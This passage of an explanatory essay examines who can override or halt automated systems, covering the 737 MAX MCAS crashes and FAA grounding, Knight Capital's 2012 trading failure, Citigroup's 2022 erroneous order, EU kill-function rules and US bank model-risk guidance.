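The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control-feel system had come on. He did not record the continuous stall warning or his use of the cutout switches. He also sent the airline a separate electronic report, which did mention trim running in the wrong direction. Maintenance staff flushed the equipment that supplies the airspeed and altitude readings, cleaned an electrical connector, tested the systems and released the aircraft. Those steps fitted the symptoms in the log but left the faulty sensor in place.

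The next crew therefore could not learn from the log about the stall warning or the switches that had solved the problem. They took off from Jakarta on 29 October as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the pilots kept countering it with electric trim but did not use the cutout switches. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The first crew's override had saved their flight but had not made the aircraft safer. A fuller log entry would have given Lion Air a reason to ground that aircraft for repair, which it could have done without a regulator's order. But the entry would not have changed MCAS on any other 737 MAX. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. These included design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019).

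### The FAA's directive and its estimate of further crashes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the 737 MAX in 2017, responded to the crash on 7 November with *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-23-51* (2018). The directive warned that a high reading from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". It told pilots to use the cutout switches, following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command from the crew. AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* reported that airlines had three days to revise their manuals but could keep flying the aircraft.

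The directive did not mention MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA had deleted the name from a draft. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, and most 737 MAX crews had not heard of it before.

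The FAA meant the directive as a temporary measure while Boeing redesigned the software. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that the aircraft could keep flying in the meantime because "Pilots are part of the system". Boeing officials made much the same argument to American Airlines pilots on 27 November and predicted that the repair would take about six weeks.

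On 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. They assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, and that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to a false activation. Even with the directive in force, they estimated more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths. A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the figures on 11 December. The committee could not establish which senior leaders knew about them, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details.

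The estimate of 15 crashes assumed that MCAS would go unrepaired for 30 years, but the FAA expected a repair by July 2019, when the fleet would still be small. If the crashes are spread evenly over 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years), there is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate roughly 270 aircraft-years, which implies a 3% chance of another crash before the repair. Officials who trusted the assumptions may have found that tolerable, although 3% is a high risk for an accident that could kill more than 150 people.

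The estimate also depended heavily on how well pilots would respond. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to 150 crashes over the fleet's lifetime, and the chance of a crash before July would rise to about 24%. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two accidents, bringing the fleet exposed to the fault to 387.

### Why the cutout switches did not save Flight 302

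Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders. The sensor on the captain's side began to give false readings soon after take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots partly corrected the trim and used the cutout switches within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS command.

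The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser set well towards nose-down, so both pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At high speed, air pressure on the tail makes the trim wheel much harder to turn.

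The recorder shows that more than two minutes after the crew used the switches to cut power to the trim motor, two brief electric trim inputs moved the stabiliser. The motor must have had power again, probably because the crew had turned the switches back on to get help with the trim. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew did not regain control.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian final report named repeated MCAS commands and their "unrecoverable" effect as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, agreed that MCAS played a part but objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures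 available at the time. Former NTSB member John Lauber also wanted more investigation of the crew's actions, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

Even if the NTSB is right, the crew had to control their speed and use electric trim to relieve the nose-down force before cutting the trim's power with the two switches. The 2018 directive said that pilots could use electric trim first, but a crew that used the switches too early could make the next step harder.

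### The order in which regulators grounded the aircraft

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its own 737 MAXs after the crash. Other countries' regulators did not wait for the FAA.

| Date in March 2019 | Regulators that grounded the aircraft | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| **11 March** | China, then Indonesia | Told other regulators that it had no data on which to act |
| **12 March** | Singapore, Australia and Malaysia, then Britain and other European countries, followed by the EU's aviation safety agency | Said in the evening that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
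| **13 March** | Canada, then the United States | Grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m. in Washington |

The FAA grounded the MAX about 85 hours after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Its order covered US airlines, which operated 74 of the 387 aircraft, and flights in US territory. The FAA could not have grounded Ethiopian Airlines' fleet in December either, but because it had certified the design, a grounding order then would have given regulators elsewhere a strong reason to act.

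The FAA said it was waiting for evidence. On 12 March it reported that its review of the fleet had found no systemic performance problems, and that no other regulator had supplied data to justify a grounding. The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that Flight 302's flaps were retracted, one of the conditions for MCAS to activate. Bahrami then told the acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, that the FAA needed to ground the fleet.

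The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused the FAA and Boeing of having gambled with public safety after the first crash. It rejected Dickson's testimony that the agency had not known the root cause when it estimated the risk. Dickson later said in written answers that the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and had already decided that MCAS needed a design change.

A 2023 review by the transport department's inspector general was milder, finding that the FAA had delayed the grounding to obtain and interpret more detailed data and had not overridden recommendations from its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. HSToday reported that the agency's steps were consistent with its normal process for assessing risk after an accident. But that process was weak, because its guidance had not changed in more than a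 decade and the FAA lacked measurable data on human performance. An earlier report by the inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

It was reasonable to wait for flight data before deciding what had caused the second crash, but a temporary grounding should have required less evidence. If the similarity between the crashes had been a coincidence, airlines would have cancelled flights for a few days and then put the aircraft back into service. The December estimate also implied that another MCAS crash before July was unlikely, so the crash of a second new 737 MAX minutes after take-off in March was itself a reason to doubt the estimate.

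The FAA acted faster in January 2024, grounding 171 aircraft "within hours" after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. That decision was easier because the hole in the fuselage was obvious, while the similarity between the two earlier flights took several days to establish.

### What the FAA assumed about pilots

Until the second crash, the FAA treated the existence of a pilot override as a reason not to ground the aircraft. That reasoning holds only if nearly every crew recognises the problem, has time to respond and is physically able to complete the procedure.

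The fault was harder to recognise than the directive implied. MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas a pilot might expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously. The movement also came with a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings, which could suggest several other faults. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive's long list of symptoms did not point clearly to MCAS. She criticised the FAA for not explaining how MCAS used the sensors and for not requiring training on it. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but because of a software error it worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft.

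Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The NTSB found that this assumption did not account for several alarms going off at once. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, so the agency may have lacked the best available warning about its one-in-100 assumption.

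Flight 302 showed that a crew could identify the fault, use the correct switches and still be physically unable to turn the trim wheel. In its estimate, the FAA classified a pilot's response as either correct or incorrect and did not account for correct responses that came too late.

The investigations covered three flights with false MCAS activations, and two of them crashed. If each crew independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 0.03%. Three flights are too few to establish the true rate, and two of them involved the same aircraft and sensor. Other crews may also have recovered without anyone recording the cause, since the first Lion Air flight attracted attention only after the next one crashed. Even so, the two crashes make it hard to believe that crews would succeed 99% of the time.

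The directive could still have reduced the risk, and the FAA was right to give pilots a procedure immediately. The agency could also have grounded the aircraft or, short of that, required simulator training before pilots flew the 737 MAX again, so that they would have experienced the combination of alarms before facing it with passengers on board.

### Conditions for return to service

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) says the agency had identified seven safety issues through work with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent review panels. The table lists each issue from the FAA's review with the main change that addressed it.

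| Safety issue | Main change |
|---|---|
| MCAS used a single sensor | MCAS activates only if both sensors agree |
| MCAS could reset and push repeatedly | It activates only once in response to a false reading |
| MCAS could move the stabiliser too far | Its effect has a limit that pilots can overcome with the control column |
| Crews might not recognise the fault or respond in time | Revised procedures and new training, including simulator sessions |
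| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | New display software |
| Other faults could cause a runaway stabiliser | Software that uses both flight control computers, and rerouted trim wiring |
| Maintenance procedures related to MCAS | A test of the angle-of-attack sensors on each aircraft |

Boeing had announced three changes to MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service. With these changes, a single faulty sensor should no longer activate MCAS, and pilots can overcome an activation without first using the cutout switches. Crews still have the switches, but safety depends less on how quickly they use them.

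The FAA's decision did not bind other countries. The EU's agency allowed flights again in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger service only in January 2023. In the United States, the FAA (2020) required the changes to the software, wiring and manuals. Airlines also had to complete the sensor test and a readiness flight with each aircraft before returning it to service.

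## Who can halt a trading algorithm or a bank model

The FAA had days to decide whether to ground the 737 MAX. A stockbroker whose trading software malfunctions may have only minutes, because the software can send thousands of orders before anyone finds the fault. No trader can reject those orders one at a time, so the firm needs automatic limits or someone ready to switch the system off. When a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, its staff have time to consider each recommendation, but the bank may wait a year or more to learn whether they were right to overrule the model.

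### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems traded shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings set out in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

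The system, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It once used code named Power Peg to do this, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere in the software, which left Power Peg without a working way to stop, and did not retest the code.

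In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had previously activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

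SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies. In others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have and would need to buy back.

### What Knight's staff saw and tried

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it lost any money. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

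When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the staff's monitoring tool did not display limits, send alerts or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

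Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the unwanted orders multiplied.

Removing the most recent change is a sensible first guess when software fails, but it depended on a correct diagnosis, whereas disconnecting SMARS from the market did not. Disconnecting it would have delayed some customers' orders, which mattered because SMARS handled at least 1% of US trading in listed shares. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute that SMARS kept running.

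The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and had not told technology staff when to halt it. It did not report that anyone forbade the team to disconnect the system. The table lists both gaps and others the SEC identified.

| What Knight lacked | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| A second person to check each installation | Found the server without the new code |
| A rule to retest old code after changing it | Shown in 2005 that Power Peg could no longer stop |
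| Monitoring that included the 97 e-mails | Revealed the fault before the market opened |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Exposed millions of orders generated from 212 |
| A limit on the whole firm's exposure, tied to its order systems | Blocked further orders automatically |
| Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Let staff stop trading before they understood the cause |

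Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight also knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their profits or losses passed a limit.

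### The US market access rule

The SEC penalised Knight under a rule it had adopted in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders of abnormal price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot loosen them. Each year the broker must review the controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

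A limit of this kind stops the system without anyone having to notice a problem. If Knight's $6.65 billion in unwanted positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, and a limit of $100 million would have stopped SMARS in about 40 seconds. A limit set too low would interrupt legitimate trading on busy days, but Knight had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure.

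The rule does not mention a kill switch or specify who may disconnect a system. The SEC reasoned that a broker needs guidance on disconnecting systems because it has a general duty to manage the risks of market access. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The annual certificate offered little protection. Because of a drafting error, the one Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 referred only to "processes" for complying with the rule. He believed the controls complied, but the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

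### What the EU's kill function must do

EU law is more explicit about emergency stops. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately "any or all" of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to trace every order to the algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible, so that it can cancel one trader's orders and leave the rest.

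In 2017, a firm asked whether it needed a single button to stop all its trading. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU securities markets authority's answer, states that firms must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately, and Article 12, which sets out this duty, does not mention a button.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the kill function cannot reverse completed trades and a faulty router could replace the cancelled orders within seconds. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system without disrupting the market. Every year, a firm must test its continuity arrangements, which include these shutdown plans and a policy on using the kill function.

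Compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to the kill function or contact with the people who have it, so a firm need not let them stop an algorithm themselves. They must also be able to reach whoever is responsible for each algorithm. The regulation gives compliance and risk staff authority to "challenge" the staff who run the algorithms, but it does not clearly let them order a shutdown if those staff refuse. A firm could settle this in its policy on the kill function.

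The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, and their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of an event. At the rate Knight's SMARS system was trading, it would have made more than 7,000 trades in that time. The regulation also requires the firm's system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This automatic pause suits Knight's fault better than the kill function does. It also specifies who may restart the system, which the AI Act's stop-button provision does not.

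Exchanges have powers of their own. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The copy of the same article on Better Regulation, a legal database, includes a power to suspend a member or a single trader on the venue's own initiative or at the request of the member or the regulator, among others. But a venue sees only the orders it receives, and a router like SMARS sends orders to several venues.

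### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nobody stopped the software that ran out of control at Knight. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business overrode software warnings about an enormous order. Two UK regulators investigated the Citigroup case: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises their financial soundness.

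According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader intended to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

A second fault hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price of about $7,684. The price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected.

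A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a trader could dismiss a "soft" block and continue, but could not override a "hard" one. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the order.

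The remaining $196 billion went through because Citigroup had set its hard limits badly. One limit stopped any order above $2 billion in a single company's shares, but the orders in the basket averaged about $1.3 billion. The London desk had no hard limit on the basket as a whole, although the equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The table shows the main limits that day and how the firm changed them within two weeks.

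| What the control measured | On 2 May 2022 | After the error |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | Warning at $100 million; no hard limit | Hard limit of $4 billion |
| Value of the order for one company's shares | Warning at $50 million; hard limit of $2 billion | Hard limit cut to $250 million |
| Order size compared with a normal day's trading in the share | Warning at 30%; no hard limit for orders sent to the algorithm | Hard limit of 95% |
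| Change in share price since the order arrived | Automatic suspension at 15% | Automatic suspension at 5% |

The warning about the whole basket could have been the most useful of the 711. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price data it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" instead of giving the basket's value. A clearer warning might have helped, but it might not have been enough, since the trader clicked "OK" on the next window, which showed a total of about $196 billion.

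Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another seven orders and began selling the remaining 284 in small portions spread over the day. Automatic controls suspended 242 of them partway through. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after it started. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

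### Who noticed Citigroup's error

Two teams were supposed to catch such an error. The first was on leave and had handed its monitoring to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not raise them with anyone. While share prices fell, its staff rang other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

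The same trader who had overridden the warnings found the mistake at 09:07 while checking the desk's positions in a separate risk system, and stopped the sale after several attempts to cancel the order. Citigroup was right to let traders cancel orders themselves, since waiting for either monitoring team would have prolonged the selling.

The regulators placed most of the blame on Citigroup. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA criticised the missing hard limits and a warning window that traders could dismiss without reading. It also found that the firm had raised the price-change control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls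 were poor. An error in 2018 had already cost $2.7 million and shown that the firm's monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size.

Soft warnings suit unusual orders that may be correct, since a trader may know that a client wants to sell a large holding. Hard limits suit orders so large that the firm would almost never want to send them without a second opinion. Citigroup's $4 billion limit still allows a basket nearly 70 times the size its trader intended, so the firm also needs warnings that people read.

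Under the EU regulation, a firm may release an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader can argue for the order but cannot approve the exception alone.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Banks also use statistical models to decide who can borrow, to estimate losses and to look for money laundering. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the main US guidance on these models for 15 years. It gave control staff, who check models independently of the people who build and use them, authority to restrict a model's use. It also treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model might need revision.

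On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the covering letter, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to national banks. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists other documents that the agencies rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

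The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides or give control staff explicit authority to restrict models. It keeps some of the same ideas in more general terms. It recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, and consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that performs badly. If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use, among other controls. It also recommends "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing in the bank "to effect any change".

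An expert with that much standing could presumably get a model restricted, but the bank has to decide whether she can order the restriction herself or must persuade an executive. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A bank can keep the two provisions from 2011 in its own policy, and it would be sensible to do so.

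The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, probably including a router like Knight's. It also excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve so many concerns about AI. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act will probably require a bank to suspend a credit-scoring system it suspects is dangerous, despite the Act's special monitoring rule for banks.

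### What an override rate can show

Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default. It breaks even if 10% of borrowers default, so its model recommends refusing anyone with a higher predicted risk. In one year the model recommends approving 7,000 applicants and refusing 3,000. Loan officers accept all the approvals but override 600 of the refusals (20%).

The model predicted that 4% of the approved applicants would default, and 4% did. It predicted 15%, or 90 defaults, for the 600 applicants whom officers approved against its advice. The table shows three possible results for that group, all with the same override rate.

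| Defaults among the 600 | Default rate | Bank's profit or loss on the 600 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4% | $360,000 profit | Officers know something that the model leaves out |
| 72 | 12% | $120,000 loss | Officers pick somewhat safer applicants, but not safe enough |
| 90 | 15% | $300,000 loss | The model was right about these applicants |

The bank should look for information the model is missing if there are 24 defaults, and question the officers' judgement if there are 90. With 72 defaults, the model may have overstated the risk and the officers may still have been wrong to lend. The override rate is a good reason to investigate in each case, but it cannot show whether the model or the officers made the mistake. It might also have a cause unrelated to the model's accuracy or the officers' judgement, such as a bonus for officers who make more loans.

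A single loan officer, like a single nurse, sees too few cases to settle the question. The bank can pool all 600 loans, and chance alone would very rarely produce only 24 defaults among them when 90 were expected.

Even with pooling, the bank can't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If only 24 of the 600 default, the model may still be right about the other 2,400 applicants, since officers may have picked out the safest. The same gap would appear if officers refused people the model had approved. The bank could test the model by lending to a random 100 of the 2,400. If their true default rate was 15%, the test would cost about $50,000.

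Defaults also take time to appear, so the bank would know its override rate within weeks but might wait a year or more for enough repayment records to judge the overrides. In the meantime, it can read the reasons officers gave. If 400 of the 600 overrides concerned self-employed people whose tax returns showed income the model did not count, the bank would have a plausible cause. Michigan's committee similarly acted on nurses' reports before anyone had measured the alerts' accuracy.

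Control staff could then stop using the model for self-employed applicants until its developers had added the missing income. Officers would assess those applicants without a score, and the model would still score everyone else. The restriction might delay some loans, and it would be a mistake if the officers were wrong. But the bank could reverse it when the repayment records arrived, and until then the officers would not have to keep overriding the same error.
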